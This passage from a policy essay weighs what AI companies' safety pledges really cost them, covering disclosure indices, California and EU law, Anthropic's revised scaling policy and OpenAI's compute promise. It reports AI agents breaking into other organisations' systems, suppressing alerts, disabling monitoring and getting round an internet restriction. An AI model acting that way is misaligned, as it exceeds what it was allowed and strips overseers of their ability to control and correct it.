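Not all of this resulted from the Astra finding. OpenAI was already tightening its security because its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test in July. Its August account discusses both developments together, but its September account ties the training pause to the break-in.

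| Measure | Main reason OpenAI gave |
|---|---|
| Two-week pause in some training of its latest models | The Hugging Face break-in |
| Monitoring of all training and testing with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | A wider security overhaul after the break-in |
| Monitoring of all other use of Astra with tools | The finding of 7 August |
| Pause of Astra work that did not meet the new requirements | The finding of 7 August |
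| Limited access to advanced cyber features | The Critical designation |

### Separating the report from the rule

The announcements about Astra were web pages, which cost OpenAI very little to write. The expensive part was the conduct that its framework attached to the finding. Using C for cost as before, the two can be separated:

```
cost of the rule    = C(follow the rule, keep the finding private) − C(no rule, keep the finding private)
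cost of publishing  = C(follow the rule, publish the finding) − C(follow the rule, keep the finding private)
```

Suppose that following the rule costs 100 units and publishing costs 2. A company that always follows its rules pays 102, of which publishing accounts for only 2. But if a company had a 30 per cent chance of ignoring the rule when nobody outside knew about the finding, publishing would raise its expected cost by 2 + 0.3 × 100, or 32 units. The promise to publish would then affect the company's conduct by making its promise to follow the rule harder to break.

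A company that must publish its test results and act on them has an incentive to test less thoroughly, describe results vaguely or set its threshold so high that no model reaches it. OpenAI did none of these things in August, when it acted on a preliminary result within a day. But outsiders would struggle to notice if a company chose not to run a test.

Both costs also depend on what the company would have done without the commitment. OpenAI might well have restricted Astra anyway, since its agents had just attacked another company and it had good reason to fear a repeat. In that case the rule cost less than the list of measures suggests. Publication also brought a benefit, because a company that calls its model the first to reach a critical level of hacking ability is both warning the public and telling customers how capable the model is.

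Published findings can also become evidence in court. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he cited the company's disclosure that its agents had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, and its research finding that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. Bonta calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive and wants it to give up profits from practices he considers risky. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* adds that the case relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance. Some lawyers had predicted state cases of roughly this kind when the companies signed the White House commitments, though no reporting connects the suit to those commitments.

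A company's lawyers might conclude from this that publishing less is safer, although Bonta also complains about OpenAI's "lack of transparency", and OpenAI cites its detailed technical reports in its defence. The break-in would probably have led to a lawsuit even if the company had published nothing afterwards. No court has ruled on the allegations, so it is too early to tell whether the disclosures did OpenAI more harm than good.

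### What developers disclose

The broadest measure of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academics have compiled since 2023. The third and latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored thirteen companies on 100 indicators. The average was about 40 points, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

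The fall is partly a result of changes in the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers raised the bar for several indicators and added new companies. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) advises caution about the comparison for this reason. The way the researchers gathered information also affects the comparison. In 2024 every company submitted its own report, and these reports disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators per company. In 2025 six of the thirteen companies did not submit a report, so the researchers had to look for the information themselves.

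Even so, some companies seem to have become more secretive. Under the same new criteria, Meta lost 29 points and Mistral 37, while Amazon lost 2, Anthropic 5 and Google 6. Wan and colleagues also found that some companies had stopped disclosing particular facts. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power and energy it used to train its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Such changes are better evidence than the average score because they do not depend on the scoring.

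Only nine of the 100 indicators concern a model's capabilities and risks, so a company's total score is weak evidence of how well it keeps the promise discussed here. One indicator is whether the developer tested for risks before release and disclosed the results at release. A card published 22 days late would not satisfy it. Companies generally disclose some evaluations, but often in too little detail for others to repeat them. None adequately reports how much its training data overlaps with its test questions, which matters because a model can score well on questions it has already seen.

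The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little to gain from a high one. The top three, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses, which may ask for more documentation before they buy. If so, their high scores reflect customer demand more than any pledge. IBM ranked first even though its document for the Seoul commitments contains no framework for severe risks, which shows the danger of relying on a single measure.

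Model cards for image and video generators are even less consistent. *Position* (2026), a paper about preventing AI-generated child sexual abuse material, checked public documents for 14 popular generators. Among those with a card, only OpenAI's Sora models had sections devoted to child safety and such material. Several others, including Midjourney and xAI's Grok Imagine, had no card at all. The paper cautions that a missing document does not prove a safeguard is missing. Midjourney signed neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments, so it did not break them.

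A longer card does not necessarily describe better tests. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a standard way to present evaluation results, warns that developers may treat a high completeness score as proof of quality, although the score measures only the documentation.

### What the law now requires

California has turned a large part of the promise into law and added a deadline that the voluntary texts left out. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers* explains that a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it makes a new or substantially modified model available to others.

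Every covered developer must state basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, give the results and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

| Question | Voluntary promises | SB 53, for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| When must the company publish? | No deadline | Before or at release |
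| Must it report severe risks? | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, in summary |
| Must it describe outside testing? | Yes, "if at all" | Yes, the extent of it |
| Must it discuss bias and fairness? | Yes, in the White House text | No |
| Can it withhold secrets? | Yes, by its own judgement | Yes, but it must describe and justify what it removes |

Google would find it harder to repeat the Gemini release under this law if the model exceeded the computing threshold. The Act exempts access whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate a model. A company might claim that exemption for an "experimental" release, but its case would be weak if the model had hundreds of millions of users.

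The penalties are modest. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a large developer faces fines of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue. The company in the earlier example would lose that much in less than three hours of delay. Based on the fine alone, a company could rationally launch first and publish later, but it would also have to consider the bad publicity and the chance that openly breaking the law would encourage stricter rules.

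SB 53 also affects the cost of voluntary rules. A large developer must write, publish and comply with its own safety framework. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. These requirements make it harder for a company to announce a threshold and then quietly ignore it. By August 2026, OpenAI's restrictions on Astra may therefore have been partly a legal duty, even though the law does not set the level of danger at which a company must hold back a model and OpenAI chose its own thresholds.

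New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and to report serious incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company that already complies with California's law, the publishing duties should add little, though the deadline for reporting incidents is shorter than California's usual 15 days.

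The EU emphasizes informing regulators more than informing the public. Under the AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Companies that follow the EU's voluntary code of practice for such models send the Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each one, but they need to publish only a summary, and only if this is necessary to deal with the risks. Wan and colleagues found that the code's signatories scored slightly higher for transparency than other companies. Most of the difference came from information about matters such as usage policies rather than risk evaluations.

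As with watermarking, the older pledges add little where these laws require the same conduct. They can still add something for models below the computing threshold, for subjects such as bias, and for the details that let outsiders judge a test, such as the questions, the methods and the testers' names. Google took longest to provide the testers' names in 2025, and California's law requires companies to disclose how far outside evaluators took part, but does not clearly require them to name the evaluators.

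## What refusal, lobbying and withdrawal reveal

AI companies know more than any outsider about what a promise would cost them, including how many staff a test would occupy, which launch it might delay and what they were planning to do anyway. When a company refuses to sign a pledge, lobbies against a law that would enforce it or rewrites its own policy, it may reveal something about its baseline that outsiders can't learn from the pledge's text or a compliance score. If it fights a particular clause, the clause probably requires something it would rather not do.

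How much a refusal gives away depends on what the company would have gained by signing. Let G be that gain, in goodwill or anything else, and E the effective cost the company expects:

```
the company signs if    G ≥ E
the company refuses if  G < E
```

Suppose a company, Elm, expects a pledge to cost it 6 units and bring 5 in goodwill, while its rival, Fir, expects a cost of 40 and a gain of 50. Elm refuses and Fir signs, although the pledge would cost Fir far more. A refusal shows only that a company expects the pledge to cost more than it would gain.

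Lobbying against a law is an even weaker measure, because lobbying is cheap compared with what these companies earn. A $1 million campaign that lowers a bill's chances of passing by 10 percentage points is worth paying for if the law would cost the company more than $10 million. That cost includes lawsuits and lost political influence as well as the safety work, so the campaign doesn't show which of these the company wants to avoid.

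### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the first safety framework of the kind that the Seoul companies later promised to write. Its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) required stricter safeguards for more capable models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as writing that the ASL system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up.

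Version 3.0 of the policy, released on 24 February 2026, no longer contains this pledge. Williams and Freund compare the old and new policies in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready | Pause development and deployment | No promise to pause; regular reports explain the risks and why the company is going ahead |
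| Rivals have weaker safeguards | Start from strict safeguards, with an option to relax them | Start from a lower level, and go further if rivals do or if Anthropic has a clear lead |
| Protecting weights from hostile states | Anthropic's own commitment for more capable models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Later safety levels | Safeguards for two levels ahead, though never fully defined | Safeguards for the next level only, plus a public list of non-binding goals |

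Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which did not prove that they were dangerous but made it hard to argue that they were safe. More powerful models had appeared by the time longer studies finished. The company also said that American politics had turned towards competitiveness and away from safety, and that one company might be unable to build some of the later safeguards alone. It cited the research organisation RAND, which considers protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* quotes a shorter explanation that Anthropic gave to Business Insider, in which the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

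If nobody can build a safeguard, a company can keep its promise to have one only by stopping. The cost of the old pledge at the higher levels was therefore an open-ended pause while rivals carried on, rather than a security budget.

Anthropic's choices about what to keep and what to drop fit the argument about revealed costs well. It kept its ASL-3 protections, which it had activated in May 2025 and says it introduced at "reasonable costs", and dropped the unilateral promises that it expected to be extremely expensive. The timing fits too, since the company says it wanted to restructure the policy before its models reached the higher levels. In the worked example near the start, a 1-in-100 chance of crossing the threshold gave the pause pledge an expected cost of 10. If the chance rises to 1 in 4, the same pledge has an expected cost of 250.

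The old policy had an escape clause, which complicates this reading. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The second version let it lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. That condition could easily be met in a close race, so the pledge, read literally, may have required little of Anthropic by 2026. Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the revision, stresses in his personal account *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company had always been able to change the policy. He also admits that outsiders could easily have taken it for a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

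Some critics say Anthropic's staff gave them the impression that the policy was binding. One commented under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that employees had told him so "on more than a dozen occasions". This is one person's memory of private conversations, but it is consistent with Karnofsky's admission. Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some have concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything.

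Williams and Freund suggest why Anthropic removed the pledge even though the escape clause meant it demanded little. The clause would have given Anthropic an incentive to argue that its own model added little to the danger, even when it added a lot. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since the declaration could trigger a pause. And if Anthropic had used the clause, people who had taken the pledge as binding would have been furious. The pledge could therefore be hard to escape even though its text allowed it.

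Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first, but came to think that an honest statement of what a company will do is better than a promise it won't follow. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They also value its new commitment to publish a risk report every three to six months, which has its own recurring cost, although the company still mostly judges its own progress. They worry that other companies will copy the weaker promise but not the reports.

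### Pauses that no pledge required

Within seven months of the revision, both Anthropic and OpenAI had paused some of their work. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments (in which models learn by trial and reward) for several weeks.

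OpenAI's pauses went further. Besides the two-week training pause described above, it delayed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August. It stopped another training run after an agent got round an internet restriction on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. By 25 September it had announced a pause of all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools, until it was confident in additional safeguards. Press Trust of India linked this pause to the chatbot incident, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier cases of agents probing American government websites. Three days later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October.

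Anthropic paused in August without its old pledge, which suggests that a pause of this kind was part of its baseline by then. If so, keeping the pledge until the autumn would have had no effective cost in August, even though the pause itself was expensive. Many people would still have taken the pause as proof that the pledge worked, and a scorecard might have given the company a point for it.

The comparison is imperfect. The old pledge applied when a model became too capable for its safeguards, whereas these pauses followed accidents. They were also limited to certain kinds of work and mostly lasted weeks, so they don't show that Anthropic would stop developing a dangerous model while its rivals continued. Both companies' promise at Seoul not to develop or deploy a model in the extreme case still applied, and California law now required them to follow their own published frameworks. Fear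 of lawsuits may have mattered more than any of this.

The withdrawn pledge may also have had some influence after it was gone. Anthropic's staff had planned for more than two years for the possibility of having to stop, and the managerial school would expect such habits to outlast the rule that created them. If they did, the pledge helped form the 2026 baseline, but we can't tell from the pauses whether this happened.

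### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023, two weeks before the White House announcement, OpenAI made an unusually specific promise, with a number that ought to make it easier to assess. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to working out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. A new team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, would do the work.

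OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said it had never received anything close to that share. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter and let teams request extra chips in between, but these sources said the company's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI reassigned the remaining staff of about 25.

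The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. But Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and five of the sources supported his account. Most said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive and Altman returned within days. One said it had existed from the start. None of them said the team had received what it expected.

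Whether OpenAI broke its promise is harder to establish, because the 20 per cent could mean several things. One source told Kahn that OpenAI never explained to the team whether it meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or very little until the final year. Many people also overlooked the words "secured to date" and thought OpenAI had promised 20 per cent of all its computing power, including chips it had yet to buy.

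To illustrate how much the reading matters with invented figures, suppose that the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year, and that its total capacity then doubled each year, to 200, 400 and 800 units.

| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of all computing over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 capacity every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 5.3% |
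| 5% of the 2023 capacity every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 1.3% |
| The same total, mostly in the last year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 | 1.3% |
| 20% of whatever OpenAI has each year | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 | 20% |

The most demanding reading of the commitment requires fifteen times as much as the least demanding. In the first year, the only one in which the team existed, the amount due could be 20 units or 1, depending on the reading. If OpenAI meant to provide most of the total near the end, it could still keep its promise before July 2027, even though it has dissolved the team.

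In the summer of 2024 OpenAI also widened what counts towards its commitment to give 20 per cent of its computing resources to AI safety research. Five senators asked in a letter, published by Senator Brian Schatz's office (2024), whether the company would honour the commitment. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reports that OpenAI said it would, with the share going to "safety-related research over multiple years". Altman then wrote in a post, quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers* (2024), that the resources were for "safety efforts across the entire company".

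OpenAI wrote in the original announcement that many teams would contribute, which partly supports its position. But the announcement was about controlling superintelligent systems, and OpenAI described the new team's work as an addition to its existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT. If that existing work counts towards the 20 per cent, OpenAI can meet part of the promise with computing power it would have used anyway, which reduces the depth of the commitment without changing the number.

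The rejected requests are better evidence of the promise's depth than the number. Chips were scarce, so each time OpenAI's leaders refused the team more, they showed that they preferred to use the chips for something else. Giving the team a fifth of the 2023 capacity would evidently have required a real change of priorities. OpenAI avoided most of the cost of keeping the promise, though the episode brought it bad publicity and may have contributed to the loss of some senior researchers. It had also already benefited from the promise, because the announcement served as a job advertisement and a large supply of chips helps attract scientists.

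### Meta and the European code

Unlike OpenAI, which made its promise and then neglected it, Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models when it was published in July 2025. (This code is separate from the later one on marking and labelling.) *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reported that Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the code created "a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and contained measures that went far beyond the scope of the AI Act.

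Refusing the code did not exempt Meta from the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that, as with the marking code, a company that does not sign must prove compliance another way, for instance by analysing the gaps between its own measures and those in the code. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to test its models. Signatories were promised some patience if they could not carry out every measure at once. They may also withdraw at any time. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, added that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

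The baseline is unusually clear here because it includes obeying the Act. Kaplan was therefore claiming that the code had considerable depth, while the Commission was claiming that signing would save a company work. Each had an interest in its own claim. Meta's refusal to sign at least suggests that Kaplan meant his, since the company accepted extra paperwork and attention from regulators as a result.

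Even so, Meta may have refused for reasons other than the cost of safety work. The American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, so refusing might have earned Meta some favour in Washington. Meta may also have wanted to remain free to argue in court about what the Act means, which would be harder after accepting the Commission's preferred way of complying with it.

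Other companies' decisions provide a little more evidence about the code's cost. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. All five sell advanced models, so the code was evidently not ruinous for a large developer. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright. This partial refusal is more informative than Meta's refusal because it narrows down what the company objected to. It is also consistent with xAI's shared last place in the 2025 transparency index.

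Meta later signed the EU's code on marking and labelling. This makes it less likely that Meta refuses European codes on principle, and more likely that it disliked something in the code it had refused. But by then a year had passed, the American political climate had changed, and the marking code offered its own legal advantages, so we can't tell from the comparison which clause Meta objected to.

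### The campaign against SB 1047

In 2024 California nearly passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that resembled the companies' own promises. It would have required developers of very large models to be able to shut them down and to take "reasonable care" that they did not cause a catastrophe. Developers would also have had to send the attorney general a statement of compliance, and could have faced lawsuits and civil penalties, according to Digital Insurance's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation*.

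Wiener thought the companies had no good reason to object to his bill. He told GovTech that they had signed a White House pledge to develop the technology safely and that he was only asking them to keep their word. OpenAI, Google and Meta had all signed the pledge but opposed or sharply criticised the bill.

| Objector | Main objections |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | The federal government should make the rules; the bill would slow innovation and drive talent away |
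| Meta | The bill required companies to meet standards that did not exist and put unrealistic duties on open-source developers |
| Google | California would become one of the least favourable places in the world to develop AI |
| Industry coalition | Liability regardless of fault, intrusive checks on customers and shutdown requirements |
| More than 130 startup founders and the investor Y Combinator | Vague language could "kill California tech" |

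The quotations from Google and the startups come from Local News Matters, and Meta's objection to missing standards comes from the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. In its letter, hosted by the technology trade association CCIA (2024), the coalition asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill.

Meta's complaint about open-source developers fits its business. A company that publishes its model weights can't control what others do with the copies, so a duty to prevent catastrophes is harder for it to meet than for a company that keeps its model on its own servers. This looks like a real difference in cost. The lack of agreed standards is also a fair objection, though the White House signatories had promised red-teaming without them a year earlier.

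In its letter to Senator Wiener about SB 1047, OpenAI (2024) emphasised its support for federal regulation. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He also dismissed the warning that companies would leave California, in a press release summarised in Longterm Wiki's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*. A company that objects to the level of government rather than the required conduct may expect compliance to cost little, or it may expect a high cost and prefer an argument that sounds less selfish.

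The most important difference between the White House pledge and the bill was liability. Suppose testing a model costs 20 units and the bill adds a 2 per cent chance of damages of 5,000, or 100 in expected damages. A company that already tests its models because it promised to would face only the extra 100, while one that had neglected its promise would face 120. Both would oppose the bill, and their letters might look the same, so lobbying against a law doesn't show that a company was ignoring the equivalent pledge.

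Anthropic's position was more informative because it changed when the bill did. In July 2024 the company said it would support SB 1047 if legislators amended it, objecting particularly to the state's power to punish developers before any harm had occurred. Legislators narrowed that power in August, and Anthropic then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI sent its letter of opposition the same week. The two companies sold similar products and would have had to run similar tests, so a difference in testing costs is unlikely to explain their disagreement.

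A company's silence about a provision can also mislead. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reported that Google, Meta and Microsoft wrote long letters about the bill but said little about its protections for whistleblowers. They may have thought those protections would be little burden. But hardly any company wants to argue in public against protecting employees who report danger, and OpenAI had just been through a scandal over agreements that discouraged former staff from criticising it.

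Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Senator Scott Wiener complained in a statement from his office that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public".

### Laws the companies supported

Companies support some rules. In the same month that it opposed SB 1047, OpenAI supported AB 3211, another California bill, which would have required marks in the metadata of generated images, video and audio. OpenAI had already begun adding such metadata to its images, and the bill required little more than it already planned to do. The bill did not cover text, which OpenAI had reason to find expensive to mark and for which it was withholding a working watermark.

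Anthropic endorsed SB 53, the transparency law described in the previous section, before Newsom signed it in 2025. Anthropic had been publishing a safety framework since 2023 and reports with its models, so the law required every developer it covered to do much of what Anthropic already did. In its explanation of RSP 3.0, Anthropic said it had hoped its policy would inspire laws of this kind. Its support is good evidence that it expected the law to add little to what it already did, though it may also have sincerely believed the law was a good idea.

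OpenAI kept asking for national rules. In its *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation*, it argued that consistent federal guidelines would help startups and preserve America's lead over China. On 9 September 2026 it called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. Its own pauses and monitoring had been very expensive that summer, which gave it more reason than before to want its rivals to bear the same costs. But it also faced a Senate investigation, and it may simply have been alarmed by what its agents had done.

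A large company may support a rule that is costly even for itself, because fixed costs weigh more heavily on smaller competitors. If a rule costs every developer $10 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion loses a thousandth of it, while a startup with revenue of $20 million loses half. The large company profits from the rule if it gains more than $10 million in business from startups that give up. Victor Menaldo, a political economist at the University of Washington, made this point about the 2023 White House pledges in Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI*: "The bigger established firms can kind of game it to benefit them."

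### Separating cost from strategy

A company may resist because the required conduct is costly, because it fears lawsuits, or because it wants to avoid a precedent that other states might copy. It may offer support because its own costs are low or because it hopes to burden its rivals. It may also sign without complaint because it doesn't expect anyone to enforce the promise. When the seven companies signed at the White House in 2023, officials said they would use every means they had to enforce the commitments, but Michigan Public noted that the officials had no exact plan.

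These explanations predict different behaviour when the form of a rule changes but the required conduct stays the same.

| What drives the company | A voluntary pledge | A law with small fines | A law with heavy liability | What it does when nobody requires anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The conduct is expensive | Refuses or weakens it | Opposes it | Opposes it | Does little |
| It fears lawsuits | Signs and keeps it | Accepts it | Opposes it | Already does much of it |
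| It fears a precedent | Signs and keeps it | Opposes it in a state, may accept it nationally | Opposes it in a state | Already does much of it |
| It wants to burden rivals | May sign, but prefers rules that bind everyone | Supports it | May support it if rivals would suffer more | Does it more cheaply than its rivals |
| It expects no enforcement | Signs and neglects it | Accepts it if nobody checks | Opposes it | Does little |

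Anthropic's behaviour over SB 1047 resembles that of a company worried about liability, because its position softened after an amendment to the bill's enforcement powers. Its withdrawal of the pause pledge fits the row for expensive conduct, although the expense depended on what rivals did. OpenAI's treatment of the 20 per cent promise seems to fit the last row. OpenAI's stance on state and national rules is consistent with fear of a precedent, but also with asking for a federal law because it doubts Congress will pass one.

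Meta is the hardest of the four large developers to classify. It signed the White House and Seoul commitments, refused the European code, criticised SB 1047 and later signed both the marking code and the 2026 accord. It objects most strongly to rules that would make it responsible for models other people can download, which suggests that it finds the required conduct burdensome. But the European code and SB 1047 also carried more legal consequences than the pledges it signed, so a wish to avoid liability would explain nearly the same pattern.

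An objection is most convincing as evidence of cost when it names a clause, comes mainly from the companies the clause would burden most, and disappears when lawmakers remove that clause but leave the penalties alone. Nobody ran that test on SB 1047, because the August amendments changed the duties and the penalties together. A company's internal estimate of what a clause would cost, written for its managers before its lobbyists got involved, would be better evidence than any public letter. A lawsuit such as California's against OpenAI could reveal some of these estimates.

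OpenAI's support for national rules will be easier to interpret once Congress has a specific bill to consider. If the company still supports a bill that imposes heavy liability and covers its most profitable models, it probably considers the required conduct affordable or necessary. If it supports only a version that overrides state laws and requires little more than the tests it already runs, it more likely wants to avoid stricter rules.
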